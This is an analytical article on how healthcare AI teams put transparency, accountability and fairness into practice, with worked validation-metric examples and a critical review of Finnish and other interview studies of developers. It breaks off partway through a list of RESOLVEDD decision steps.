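# How healthcare AI projects put transparency, accountability and fairness into practice

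## What the principles mean and how a healthcare AI product is built

Healthcare AI is software that learns patterns from patient records, scans or speech and applies them to medical work, such as finding a tumour on an image or estimating which patients on a ward are about to get worse. Much of it is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations. Over the past decade, governments, companies and professional bodies have published ethical principles for AI, in medicine and elsewhere. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt (2019) put the number of such statements at 84 or more. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a survey of guidelines that found them converging on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy, but adds that organisations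 interpret and apply these words very differently.

Operationalising a principle means turning it into a task, requirement, test or record that a development team actually produces. To judge whether a company has done this when it calls its medical AI transparent, accountable and fair, we first need to know what those words mean.

### The ART principles, and fairness

In *Responsible Autonomy*, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum (2017) proposed that AI systems should rest on accountability, responsibility and transparency, which she shortened to ART. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2017), published a few months later, defined the three terms more fully. In that paper, accountability is the need to explain and justify decisions and actions to users and others who deal with the system. Responsibility concerns the role of people, and the chain that links a system's decision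 back to the data and to everyone whose actions contributed to it. Transparency is the need to describe, inspect and reproduce how a system reaches decisions and adapts, and to govern the data it uses.

Dignum had fairly autonomous machines in mind, such as self-driving cars and a medicine dispenser that must choose between two patients when stock runs short. She wanted such machines to represent moral values and justify their choices by them. A hospital risk score does not do this, so the people who build it have to. In *AI Ethics in Industry*, the Finnish software researchers Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) adapted the definitions to apply to developers. They judged the "chain of responsibility" too vague to act on and treated responsibility as a developer's own sense of obligation. Accountability comes from outside, because a developer has to explain and justify decisions to those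 affected and answer for the consequences. A developer can therefore feel responsible for a product without being accountable to anyone for it.

Fairness is not one of the three principles in the framework that Vakkuri and colleagues built in late 2017. They saw it as an emerging topic then, and two years later they listed it among the things they still had to add. In healthcare, fairness means that a system serves different groups of patients equally well unless a difference is justified. It is also the principle that most obviously calls for a calculation, though there are several competing ways to measure it.

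### Three things that go by the name of transparency

Suppose a small company builds a score that estimates each hospital patient's risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, over the next 48 hours. The score is a weighted sum of eight measurements. The company's data scientists can trace any alert to the measurements behind it, and they have a full description of the patient records they used to derive the weights. The product therefore has transparency of data and algorithms, which means that people with access can see what the system learned from and why it gives a particular output.

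Now a new employee asks why the alert fires at a risk of 20% rather than 10%. Somebody chose that number in a meeting two years ago, but no minutes exist and the person who ran the meeting has left. The product lacks transparency of development, the ability to find out afterwards who decided what, when and why. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) distinguishes this from transparency of the software itself because accountability requires both. To answer for a harmful alert, a company must know how the software produced it and which choices made the software work that way.

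The hospital sees only a number on a screen. There is no disclosure either, because the company has shown the weights and training data to nobody outside the team. It could fix that in an afternoon by publishing a model card, a short structured document on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. But there would still be no record of the meeting about the 20% threshold, and a reader of the card could not tell that the record was missing.

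### Where a principle can become work

*Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), divides the life of a medical AI product into eight steps, from planning to retirement. The forum is a group of device regulators from several countries, and its draft is neither regulation nor formal guidance. The US FDA used similar headings in its January 2025 draft guidance: risk assessment, data management, model development, validation and performance monitoring. At each stage, a team makes choices that the principles could change, and it usually leaves some trace of them.

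Building a healthcare AI product starts with choosing what to predict. The kidney team might define an injury as a certain rise in a blood test, or as a doctor's diagnosis in the record. The second definition misses every patient whom no doctor diagnosed, and if doctors overlook one group more often, so will the model. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of maternal health, where a general definition of complications may leave out conditions such as fibroids that matter particularly for Black mothers. The paper also discusses which diseases get attention at all. The main US funder of medical research spends 3.4 times more per affected person on cystic fibrosis, which is more common in white patients, than on sickle cell disease, which is similarly severe and more common in Black patients. Teams usually record this stage in a project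 brief, a statement of intended use and the minutes of early meetings.

Next the team gathers and labels data. Chen and colleagues describe a real kidney injury model, developed with records from 703,782 adults, whose performance was the best of its time. Women made up only 6.38% of the training patients, and the model did worse on women. A team can catch this kind of imbalance by counting patients by sex before training. Canada and France do not record race or ethnicity in their national health databases, so teams cannot use those databases to check for racial differences. At this stage, the team should produce a description of the dataset and keep the query that extracted it and the written instructions for whoever labelled the cases.

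During training, engineers decide which measurements the model may use and adjust its settings. A model can learn patterns in how a hospital delivers care as well as patterns in its patients' biology. In one large study of laboratory tests that Chen and colleagues cite, features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. Whether to keep such features is partly an ethical choice, since access to care differs between groups. The code's version history records these decisions, often along with a log of experiments. IMDRF wants manufacturers to be able to trace which training data went into each version of a model.

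In validation, the team tests the finished model on patients whose data were not used to build it. External validation uses patients from a different place or period, which makes it a harder and more informative test. The team writes a test plan and a validation report. A plan dated before the results is more useful than one written afterward, because it prevents the team from choosing the measure that came out best.

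When the product enters a clinic, someone has to decide who receives the alert, how often, and whether a nurse can dismiss it. The human risks IMDRF lists at this stage are automation bias (trusting an automated output over one's own judgement), the opposite tendency to dismiss the software, and alert fatigue. The hospital can put accountability into practice here by naming a person with the authority to switch the score off. This stage normally produces interface specifications, usability tests, staff training material and a local policy on alerts.

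Monitoring begins after launch. Patients, laboratory equipment and coding habits change over time, so a model fitted to old data can lose accuracy, a problem known as data drift. Over-reliance may also develop over time, even if it doesn't show up in early use. The records to look for are performance logs, incident reports and a list of software changes.

Engineers write nearly all of these documents to manage their own work, not for the sake of ethics. Vakkuri and colleagues found that documentation, version control and meeting transcripts already make development transparent, because they track actions and decisions. But unless prompted, teams seldom record the reason for a decision or the alternative they turned down.

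### Reading a validation report

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 later develop a kidney injury. The invented score raises an alert for 120 of the 1,000, and 40 of those alerts are correct.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the score catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 120, or 33%. A doctor on the ward notices the second figure more, since two in three alerts are false. Lowering the alert threshold would catch some of the ten missed patients but add false alarms, so choosing a threshold means judging how many unnecessary checks are acceptable to avoid missing one injury.

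AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the injury has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting half. Here there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 ways to pair an injured patient with an uninjured one. If the injured patient has the higher score in 42,750 of these pairs and the lower score in the rest, the AUC is 0.90. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every injured patient has a higher score than every uninjured one.

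A score can have a high AUC, such as 0.90, and still produce mostly false alarms. If the score is used on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop the injury, and it ranks patients exactly as well as before, it catches 8 of the 10 and raises about 83 false alarms among the other 990. The AUC and the sensitivity stay the same, but the positive predictive value drops from 33% to about 9%.

Averages across patients can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 40 of the original 50 cases were men and 10 were women, and the score caught 36 of the men and 4 of the women. Overall sensitivity is still 80%, but it is 90% for men and 40% for women. *Assessing Phenotype Definitions for Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) cites McCradden and colleagues, who warned that measures such as sensitivity can "camouflage" health inequities and recommended that developers report these measures separately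 for each group.

Even then, the principle of fairness doesn't specify which measure should be equal, so the team has to decide. If the two wards were instead two groups of patients, one with a 5% rate of injury and the other with 1%, the score would have the same sensitivity and false alarm rate in both. That meets one respectable definition of fairness. But the score would be badly unfair by another definition, equal positive predictive value, because an alert would be right a third of the time in the first group and an eleventh of the time in the second. A stricter threshold for the low-risk group would bring the predictive values closer together, but it would also miss more of that group's injuries.

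### Reasons to doubt that principles change practice

Mittelstadt built a general argument on difficulties like these. AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which have had real influence on doctors, but Mittelstadt doesn't expect them to have the same success because AI development lacks four things that medicine has: a common aim, with a duty to put the patient's interests first; a long professional history that has established what good conduct is; proven methods for turning principles into practice; and legal and professional accountability. For example, a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, while a software engineer expelled from a professional society can keep working.

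The point about methods matters most to development teams. To turn a principle into a specification, someone must derive a more specific norm and then a technical requirement, and must justify the choice made at each step. Companies that agree on a principle can therefore still choose different requirements. For example, two companies can both keep a commitment to fairness even if one equalises sensitivity across groups and the other equalises positive predictive value.

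This is a strong argument for expecting trouble, but it rests on comparison and on other people's studies. Mittelstadt did not measure what any AI team did. The most useful evidence he cites is a meta-analysis of codes of conduct, which found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour, while codes that organisations built into their culture and enforced did have an effect. That counts against unenforced principles more than against principles as such. His contrast is also weakest in healthcare, where a company selling to hospitals deals with clinicians who owe duties to patients, and its product may fall under medical device law. Mittelstadt grants that private firms develop many new therapies within strict rules that protect patients. Principles may also work slowly, by changing what a profession regards as normal. In his account, American medicine's code of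 ethics began in 1847 with a paternalistic duty to benefit patients and gradually came to give weight to their autonomy.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the field's largest professional bodies, affects developers' decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most of them adapted from real questions on a programmers' forum, and for each picked one of two actions or "unsure".

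The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or for professionals. The result was the same when they excluded the two students who had barely looked at the material.

That result has been cited for more than it shows. The control group had also been told that ethics mattered, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder and does not show what happens with neither. On some dilemmas the code could hardly have improved students' choices, since 32 of the 34 in the control group already declined to copy company data to a personal drive. On others the groups did differ, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. In the dilemma about collecting user data, 8 of the 29 students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 15 of the 34 who did not. McNamara and colleagues also point out that they measured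 what people said they would do. Vakkuri and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence that developers "had not changed their ways of working at all", although it did not observe how anyone worked. The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that giving developers a code and asking them to bear it in mind probably does not change their choices much.

Of the 63 students, 19 recognised one dilemma as the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and all 19 were unwilling to write software that cheats a test. Students who did not mention the scandal were more likely to be willing. This incidental finding suggests only weakly that concrete cases influence developers more than general rules, because students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

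### How anyone can know what a team did

Most research on ethics in AI development relies on interviews. Interviews are the best way to learn how developers understand a word like "responsibility", but they are weak evidence of what developers did. After pilot interviews for their experiment, McNamara and colleagues concluded that people might not remember the ethical decisions they had made at work and might not be comfortable discussing them face to face. Managers who speak for a company also have reasons to present it well, which makes an admission that nobody considered a risk more believable than a claim that everybody did.

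Observation, where a researcher sits in on meetings and watches the work, shows more directly what people do. It is slow, so it covers few teams, and companies that allow it are unlikely to be typical. People may also raise ethical questions because the observer is there.

An ethics-based audit checks an organisation's conduct against stated principles, beyond what the law requires. Auditors can see documents and speak to staff that outside researchers have no access to. The audit's value depends on who chose its scope, who paid for it, and whether the auditors could examine the software or only the procedures around it, since engineers may ignore even an excellent procedure.

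Documents written at the time are harder to change to fit a later account, and a dated code change that follows a dated complaint is about the strongest evidence of influence available. But a missing record does not prove that a discussion never happened, and a form that a team filled in for a regulator may contain little about how the team reached its decisions. Public documents are weaker evidence still, because the company chose what to put in them.

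Outcome studies measure how many injuries the alert caught, in which groups, and whether patients fared better. If the comparison group is sound, they are the best evidence of whether a product is fair or safe in use, but they reveal very little about why it performs as it does. If the kidney score improves for women after an update, the cause could be a fairness review or a larger dataset the company bought for commercial reasons, and only the team's own records would show which.

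## Three Finnish healthcare prototypes built without an ethics process

Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed eight people on three healthcare AI projects in Finland to learn what developers do about ethics without a set process. They published first results in 2019, and a longer analysis followed in *This is Just a Prototype* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020). Jantunen, a co-author of that paper, also used the interviews for a master's thesis, *Practical Implications of Ethics in AI Development* (2020), which describes the products, prints the interview questions and reports each person's answers. Readers can use the thesis to check several of the published conclusions, some of which are less well supported than others.

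### The products, the people and the choice of healthcare

The first prototype uses students' questionnaire answers to estimate their risk of social marginalisation, meaning future isolation. It gives results for individual students and for whole schools. The team had run it on real survey data but had not shared the results outside the team.

The second prototype is a digital version of a memory test that doctors give patients. It uses speech recognition and machine vision, and the team hoped it would help detect Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions. A person can take the test alone or with a helper, and a doctor is supposed to make any diagnosis.

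The third prototype lets people find rooms and offices in a building by typing or speaking. Both papers classify it as a healthcare product, though Jantunen describes a trial on a university campus.

The researchers spoke to a data analyst, a consultant and a project coordinator about the marginalisation tool, to two developers and a project manager about the memory test, and to two developers about the navigation tool. The 2019 paper calls the three organisations "case companies", but according to Jantunen, all eight worked for the University of Jyväskylä, which also employed the researchers, and six of them were research assistants. Many saw themselves more as researchers than as developers.

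Vakkuri and colleagues chose healthcare because they expected its developers to pay more attention to ethics. Medicine has a long tradition of ethics, medical software can influence decisions about a patient's health, and Finland regulates its tax-funded health service closely, especially its handling of patient data. If teams in such a field neglect ethics, teams elsewhere probably do too. But these projects were a weak test of that expectation, because only the memory test looks much like a medical product, and the navigation developers said that anyone could find the information their tool returned with an ordinary search engine.

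The 2020 paper also calls the projects "startup-like" because the teams had little time or money and worked by experiment towards a functioning demonstration. It argues that such projects are representative of AI development because much of it happens in startups, and cites a Forbes list of promising AI companies. A university project staffed by research assistants is quite different from the companies on that list.

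### From a quotation to a conclusion

The researchers held the interviews face to face and in Finnish, so that nobody would shorten an answer because of weak English. Jantunen lists ten groups of prepared questions, about topics such as problems during development, possible misuse, who would be responsible for any harm, and whether the product could show the basis for its conclusions. None of them uses the word "ethics". The interviewees did not know how far the study was about ethics, although they must have had some idea, because they knew the research group was called AI Ethics.

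The researchers first gave each quotation in the transcripts a code, a short label for its content, and revised the list of codes as they went. They then sorted the coded material into concerns and actions.

The distinction comes from *Commitment Nets in Software Process Improvement* (Abrahamsson, 2002). Abrahamsson, who later co-wrote both Finnish papers, wanted to understand companies' attempts to improve how they write software. Nearly two-thirds of these attempts had failed or fallen short. Practitioners and researchers agreed that such attempts need commitment, but they could not explain well how it forms.

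In the commitment net model, an actor can be a person, a team or an organisation. Drivers, such as a customer's demand or a manager's ambition, give rise to the actor's concerns and actions, and the actions have intended or unintended outcomes. Commitment requires both a concern and an action that matches it. Abrahamsson gives the example of a man who says he is committed to preserving nature but never recycles, attends a meeting or hands out a leaflet. We would conclude that the commitment does not exist. An observer also has to find out what concern lies behind an action, because someone handing out leaflets in the rain may care about nature or may just need the money.

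One developer on the memory test said the team had talked about the risks of decision support systems, "but it doesn't really affect what we do". The papers do not include the researchers' codes, but a label such as "aware of decision-support risks" would fit this remark. In the second stage of the analysis, the risk counts as a concern, but the developer describes no action to match it. The researchers then compared each person's concerns and actions with those of the other interviewees, and finally with a framework built on Dignum's three principles. Vakkuri and colleagues place the remark under transparency, where it supports their conclusion that developers recognise transparency as a goal but do not formally pursue it.

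The method can only identify actions that somebody mentions. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), a companion study of six people at five companies, lists their concerns and actions side by side in tables. Where the researchers found no action to match a concern, they wrote "No recognized actions", which appropriately allows for actions that nobody mentioned.

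### What the developers felt responsible for

When the researchers asked about responsibility, interviewees often talked about getting the work done. The project manager on the memory test mentioned "reporting and keeping the project on schedule". Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that developers feel most responsible for ordinary software development problems, such as finding bugs and meeting project goals.

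The wording of the question may explain some of this. The Finnish wording often did not separate responsibility from accountability, and Jantunen translates it as "responsibility/accountability". The project manager and one of the navigation developers thought a question about their responsibility in the project was about their tasks. An earlier question had asked which tasks they were responsible for, which probably encouraged that reading.

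All three interviewees from the marginalisation tool project feared that its use or misuse could cause harm, for instance if someone used it to rank schools by their students' problems. The 2020 paper concludes that developers are personally concerned about the ethics of their products but do little about it. It adds that interviewees seemed to notice many of the problems only when asked.

The marginalisation team collected its data anonymously and left small schools out of the analysis, which made it practically impossible to endanger an individual student. So at least one team acted on a concern, even if nobody on the team called it ethics. Neither paper mentions this.

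Interviewees on all three projects thought their product could do little harm because they saw no way for it to injure anyone. The data analyst accepted that the marginalisation tool might affect regional funding or lead a school to do something useless, but said "no one is going to die because of it". That standard excludes most of what could go wrong with a memory test. A person who takes the test alone and scores badly may spend weeks fearing dementia before seeing a doctor, and someone who wrongly scores well may put off seeing one. The memory team thought it was enough to stress that the software advises doctors and does not diagnose, and assumed that users would not be curious about how it worked.

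Several people said they had not considered ethical issues because they were making a prototype. The data analyst said that an experiment meant to show that something is possible "doesn't really have any responsibility issues in it". This is partly reasonable. Jantunen reports that any test users either knew the product was unfinished or tried it in controlled conditions, and a full ethical review of a room finder would take more time than it was worth.

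Vakkuri and colleagues answer that prototypes influence the products developed from them, and that early design decisions, such as how the system will learn, can be difficult to undo. In the memory test, for example, the choice of speech recogniser largely determines whose speech the finished product will understand. By the time a hospital asks about regional accents, the team may have built the scoring and the screens around that recogniser.

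The third conclusion about responsibility is that developers' responsibility is unclear, and Jantunen's counts support this. Five of the eight interviewees said that users would be responsible for harm if they had been told about the product's flaws or that it was a prototype. Five named the developers, and three named the university or another institution. Half named more than one party, and four said their team had never discussed the question. Jantunen later wrote a doctoral thesis on ethics in AI development. The University of Jyväskylä's news release about the thesis, *Dissertation* (2025), still lists a clearer division of responsibilities among developers as something that would help.

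### Errors, misuse and life after release

On accountability, Vakkuri and colleagues found that the teams knew they had to secure personal data and obey the law, but some had not yet taken the necessary steps. A developer working on the memory test admitted the team had so far not paid much attention to data safety.

The developers also felt accountable for handling errors. They tested the software on different uses, for example, and on the marginalisation tool they checked one another's work. But according to the 2020 paper, they mostly had programming errors in mind, and considered the software free of errors if the program they wrote it in showed no red lines. The consultant on the marginalisation tool said that algorithms did the calculations, "so it doesn't really make mistakes", but a formula can be calculated correctly and still pick out the wrong students.

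The paper concludes that developers consider misuse and error scenarios only during development, without thinking about the product's later use. It also finds that they have no plans for unexpected behaviour that might result from machine learning or from using the product in new settings.

Jantunen's account of the interviews is more favourable. Six of the eight interviewees had thought about how someone might misuse their product, although the interviewer forgot to ask one of the six about this. Six had thought about possible errors. One of the memory developers worried that users would trust their score unconditionally, and the coordinator of the marginalisation tool wanted to supply it only to organisations that would handle it responsibly.

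Most of this is concern without action, so both accounts can be right. However, the navigation tool had a feedback button that let users report wrong answers. That is a practical measure for catching errors in use, but according to the 2020 paper, only the memory team took any practical measures.

The finding about machine learning also needs a qualification. Vakkuri and colleagues mean systems that keep learning from new data once in use. According to Jantunen, none of the three products learned new behaviour by itself, so the lack of a plan for it was a smaller omission than it sounds. The two teams that relied on outside speech recognition did face a similar risk, because an update from the supplier could change how their product behaved, and none of the accounts mentions a plan for that.

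The 2020 paper classes these last two conclusions as contradicting the existing literature, but they show only that these developers had not followed published guidelines on preparing for misuse and unexpected behaviour, not that the guidelines were wrong.

### A split result on transparency

The marginalisation team said it understood its product. Its members had mathematical training and used methods they knew in depth. The project coordinator said they could show the model's parts and what influenced each one, and called it "a very transparent algorithm".

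The other two teams understood the components they had written, but built them on ready-made AI software that they could not explain. Vakkuri and colleagues describe such systems as partly black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other.

The speech recogniser used in the memory test gave a confidence score, an estimate of how likely it was that a word or sentence had been recognised correctly, but no explanation of the score. The project manager told Jantunen that the team could not always fix the product's errors, and did not always need to, since many came from speech recognition software that others had made. If a patient with slurred speech remembered a word correctly but the software recognised a different one, the patient could lose a point for memory, and nobody on the team could say why the software had made the mistake.

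Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that black boxes are a typical issue in AI development, but two projects out of three are weak evidence for such a general claim. They attribute the problem partly to a lack of mathematical understanding. However, the comparison does not really isolate the effect of mathematical understanding, because the teams had different tasks. A trained person can fully inspect some statistical methods for linking questionnaire answers. Speech recognition is much harder to inspect, so even with a mathematician, the memory team would probably still have ended up with a component that nobody could interpret.

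Jantunen reports that the marginalisation team's product also used outside software, the commercial data analysis package SPSS Modeler, and that the coordinator thought its graphical interface made all the settings easy to inspect. The team had members who understood what the interface showed.

The marginalisation team pursued transparency, but not for ethical reasons. Transparency was a formal requirement of the project according to the 2019 paper, while the team had business reasons according to the 2020 paper. These explanations are compatible, but the first is hard to reconcile with the general conclusion that developers do not formally pursue transparency, because this team apparently did. The memory test's developers also acknowledged that transparency could be important, but nobody required it and the managers set aside no resources for it.

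Vakkuri and colleagues report that all three projects did have transparency of development. The teams had formal strategies for making decisions, which helped them keep track of the larger choices, and they documented choices made in the code. They also used version control, software that stores successive versions of the code and records who changed what and when. According to this account, the memory team could find out who had connected the speech recogniser and on what day, although it could not explain why the recogniser misheard a word.

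The 2019 paper claims that current practices are "already capable of producing" transparency of development. The 2020 paper concludes only that established practices such as code documentation and code review "support" it.

### Whether version control makes development transparent

If the bolder claim is true, development teams already get much of the transparency they need from tools they use anyway. That would be the most encouraging result in the study, but it is also one of the least well supported.

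Neither paper quotes an interviewee on the subject or reports that a researcher looked at the code history, read the documentation or tried to trace a decision from start to finish. Abrahamsson's original study of commitment drew on more than 30 interviews, as well as internal company documents, emails, research diaries and notes of corridor conversations. The Finnish papers applied its model to interviews alone. In their five-company study, Vakkuri and colleagues found similar support for documentation among developers, but acknowledged that whether the companies had enough of it "remains unknown".

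The interviews also provide some more direct evidence. The interviewers asked each person whether anyone could trace a single function of the product to the programmer or designer behind it, and whether the product could show the basis for its conclusions. The table summarises the answers Jantunen reports.

| Project | Interviewee | Could one trace a function to its developer? | Could the product show the basis for its conclusions? |
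|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalisation tool | Data analyst | Not to an individual | It gives reasons when it will not perform a function, but misses human slips such as mistyped values |
| Marginalisation tool | Consultant | No answer; took the question to be about data | Yes, in detail |
| Marginalisation tool | Project coordinator | At least to the core group | Probably, if someone inspects the links in its interface |
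| Memory test | Programmer | No | No |
| Memory test | Software developer | Probably, because team members recognise each other's work | It shows values but not reasons, apart from some explanations by the speech recogniser |
| Memory test | Project manager | Only to the research group | Partly, through a confidence score |
| Navigation tool | Front-end developer | Unsure, but suspected that one could find the names | Yes, if someone repeats the search |
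| Navigation tool | Back-end developer | Not to an individual, only to the group's members | Yes, if someone repeats the search |

Jantunen counts three of the eight as saying that one could trace functions to their developers with reasonable effort: the coordinator, the project manager and the back-end developer. But all three meant tracing them to a group. Only the software developer on the memory test clearly thought that the team could identify an individual, because colleagues recognized each other's work. That relies on the colleagues' memory and doesn't show whether the project kept records of who developed what.

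The answers do not prove the 2020 paper wrong. Some people seem to have thought the question was whether an outsider could discover their names, which has little to do with version control. A developer might also have had a complete change history and not thought of it during the interview. Still, if all three teams could readily trace who had done what, more than one of the eight people would probably have said so.

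The "formal" strategies for decisions are also hard to find in Jantunen's thesis. Six of the eight described choosing the product's functions by agreement. The project director approved decisions on the marginalisation tool, and an outside expert had the final say on the memory test. These arrangements settle who has authority, but Jantunen does not mention anyone writing down what was agreed.

Two teams told the researchers that being small made it easy to follow what everyone was doing, even without a system. That is surely true while the same three people share a project, but being small helps much less when a research assistant graduates and a successor has to work out whether the memory test deducts a point for a long pause, and why.

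Vakkuri and colleagues define transparency of development as also covering the reasons for decisions. Version control shows who changed the code and how, but it records the reason only if the developer writes it down.

For example, the marginalisation tool's history might show that on 12 March the data analyst doubled the weight of a question about eating lunch alone and added the note "update criteria". Anyone with access to the history could see who made the change, what it was and when, but not whether the analyst had read a study about school lunches, was following the director's instructions, or liked the new results better. A student whom the tool wrongly marked as at risk would have good reason to want to know why the weight was changed.

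More important choices may not appear in the code's history. A team has to decide what counts as marginalisation and which survey to use, and it may well do this before anyone writes any code. If it rejects a second survey that has more answers from immigrant students, no entry records that decision. Teams also often store large or sensitive datasets outside version control, where someone can replace a file without the code's history recording the change.

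Version control can still help with accountability. Its entries are dated, developers create them as they work, and a team can use the same tools to record its reasons through explanatory notes, reviewers' questions with the author's replies, or links to the complaints that prompted changes. The 2020 paper's more cautious word, "support", is therefore fair. To justify "producing", someone would have to pick ten important choices, give the records to a person outside the team, and see how many of the choices that person could explain.

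As far as the papers report, only the teams could consult their code histories and documentation. They kept no separate record of ethical decisions because they had no process for creating one.

### What eight interviews can support

Vakkuri and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their sample was small for far-reaching conclusions. In the 2020 paper they add that generalising from qualitative case studies is always difficult, and that all their cases were Finnish, whereas US companies might pay more attention to AI ethics. They also warn that words like "accountability" may not mean quite the same thing in Finnish, and that their framework is only one way of looking at the subject. The framework leaves out fairness, and none of the prepared questions is about whether a product works equally well for different groups. The study therefore does not show whether the memory team had thought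 about, for example, people who speak Finnish as a second language.

The authors do not list the single employer among their limitations. Jantunen does, and counts it among the most significant.

Vakkuri and colleagues defend their use of case studies by citing the management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt, who argued in 1989 that researchers can build theories from them. They consider the method especially suitable for a new area of research, as the practice of AI ethics was at the time, and point out that they had three cases to compare instead of one.

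This is a reasonable defence of some of the conclusions. A single good example is enough to show that a team can worry about a problem and do nothing about it, or can keep track of its code without understanding its product. Finding out how often that happens would require studying many more teams, chosen differently. The claim of "complete ignorance of ethical consideration" in AI projects, made in the 2020 paper's abstract, goes beyond the evidence and does not fit the worries that the same paper reports.

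The paper attributes the gap between concern and action partly to a lack of methods and tools, and calls on researchers to develop them. The interviews support another explanation at least as well: nobody with authority had asked for anything more. The marginalisation team made its product understandable when required to, but the memory team had no such requirement and did not.

Vakkuri and colleagues found something similar at the one healthcare company in their five-company study. Its head of development told them about documentation, audits and an audit trail, and the researchers list customers, the market and regulation as the drivers. The company had also removed some functions to make its system more predictable. The head of development said the rules were so strict and clear that the team thought less about ethics.

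## Giving developers an ethics method or an ethicist

The Finnish prototype study attributed part of the gap between developers' worries and their actions to a lack of methods and tools. If that is right, developers elsewhere should report the same lack, and a team given a method or a trained ethicist should build something different. There is a fair amount of evidence on what developers lack, but much less on whether such help changes their products.

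### Whether other developers lack the means

For *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues surveyed 249 people at 211 software companies, 106 of which developed AI. Of the companies, 111 were Finnish, 53 were American, and the rest came from 18 other countries. The researchers interviewed most respondents in person and bought the American answers from an online survey panel.

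When asked who would be liable for what their software did, 39% of respondents skipped the question or chose "I don't know". Yet 49% of those who answered a question about personal responsibility said they would feel responsible for any harm the software caused. On documentation, 26% said theirs was scarce or missing, and 43% thought it was enough to produce whatever regulation required. Most respondents considered their systems predictable, although 34% of the companies had had problems because a system did something unexpected.

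In the survey, about 43% of the companies said they could trace decisions back to individuals. That figure may be too high, because many of these companies gave written answers that made the researchers doubt that their working practices allowed this.

Vakkuri and colleagues planned to measure how much more AI companies knew about AI ethics than other software companies. The two groups' answers were so similar that the researchers pooled them. They concluded that published guidelines had not notably affected practice. That is plausible, but the survey was run only once, so it cannot show whether practice had changed since the guidelines appeared. The survey had no questions about fairness, and the article does not report healthcare results separately.

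For *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026), Fantus, Li and colleagues held two online focus groups in 2024 with 13 people working on medical AI at five US academic institutions. Seven were graduate students or research assistants, five were faculty members and one was a programmer. Their projects included predicting Alzheimer's disease, reading medical scans and analysing patient records.

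The participants had learned about ethics informally, from articles, social media, supervisors and seminars, and several had learned about it from academic journals. One had studied ethics at medical school but paid it no attention in machine learning research until reviewers raised it in comments on a manuscript. Reviewers can hold up a publication, so this developer was responding to people with power over the work, as was the Finnish team that had to make its product transparent.

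Participants asked for clearer guidelines, checklists and more training. They also wanted someone who understood AI on the boards that approve research on people, because dealing with those boards had left several participants more confused. Some wanted a bioethicist, a specialist in the ethics of medicine and biology, on the research team.

The study had 13 participants, but the quotations about the journal reviewers, the lack of training, and the wish for a checklist and more training all come from one of them. Others may have agreed, but Fantus and colleagues do not report how many did. The researcher who led the discussions had introduced herself as a specialist in clinical ethics and bioethics, which probably made it easier for participants to ask for a bioethicist than to say that ethics was a nuisance.

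An ethics method would not have solved every problem the participants raised. One participant, who worked on radiation therapy, feared that a model built only on the team's own data would be unfair to Black and Asian patients, and proposed working with other institutions to obtain more varied data. A checklist might have revealed the problem sooner, but the team would still have needed the additional data.

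Other developers do not want the help. Weidener and Fischer (2024), in *Role of Ethics in Developing AI-Based Applications in Medicine*, analysed interviews with seven experts in Germany, each with at least five years' experience of medical AI. Some considered ethics essential, and one said that their team regularly discussed bias. But a developer of clinical decision support software said that ethical aspects "do not play a role for me" while the first task was to get a system working well. Another such developer told the interviewer, "Please stop bothering me on the topic of ethics in AI."

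Weidener and Fischer suspect that slow approval by research ethics committees caused this irritation, though they acknowledge that the experts gave no specific reasons. Two of the seven experts mentioned commercial pressure. One, a data scientist working on radiology, said that people paid by companies have to make a product that does well financially.

Seven interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, but they show that lacking the means to address ethical issues is only part of the problem. A method can help developers who want to act but do not know how, though it helps much less if their employer rewards only accuracy and speed.

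### A nine-step procedure and a deck of cards

Wubineh, Deriba and Gemeda (2026) argue in *Ethical concerns and strategies for implementing artificial intelligence in healthcare* that existing checklists for ethical AI lack technical activities that a team could carry out. They also cite an earlier review of 33 articles that found limited adoption of ethics frameworks in healthcare AI.

RESOLVEDD asks a team to do more than tick boxes. It is a decision procedure from business ethics, devised by Pfeiffer and Forsberg to teach practical ethics to undergraduates with no background in philosophy. It does not commit its users to any one ethical theory. Suppose the developers of the Finnish memory test had used it to decide whether someone who takes the test alone at home should see the score. The letters of the name stand for nine steps:

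1. Review the facts. Some people take the test with nobody present, and their next appointment may be weeks away.
2. Estimate the problem. A bad score could frighten a healthy person, but hiding it would keep people from information about themselves.
3. List possible solutions. The software could show the score at once, send it only to a doctor, or show it with advice and a number to call.
4. Work out the likely outcomes. Sending scores to doctors creates work for them, and a doctor may not read one promptly.
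5. Consider the likely impact on people's lives, including the patient's family.
6. Identify the values that each solution upholds or violates, such as honesty or protection from distress.
7. Evaluate the solutions against one another.
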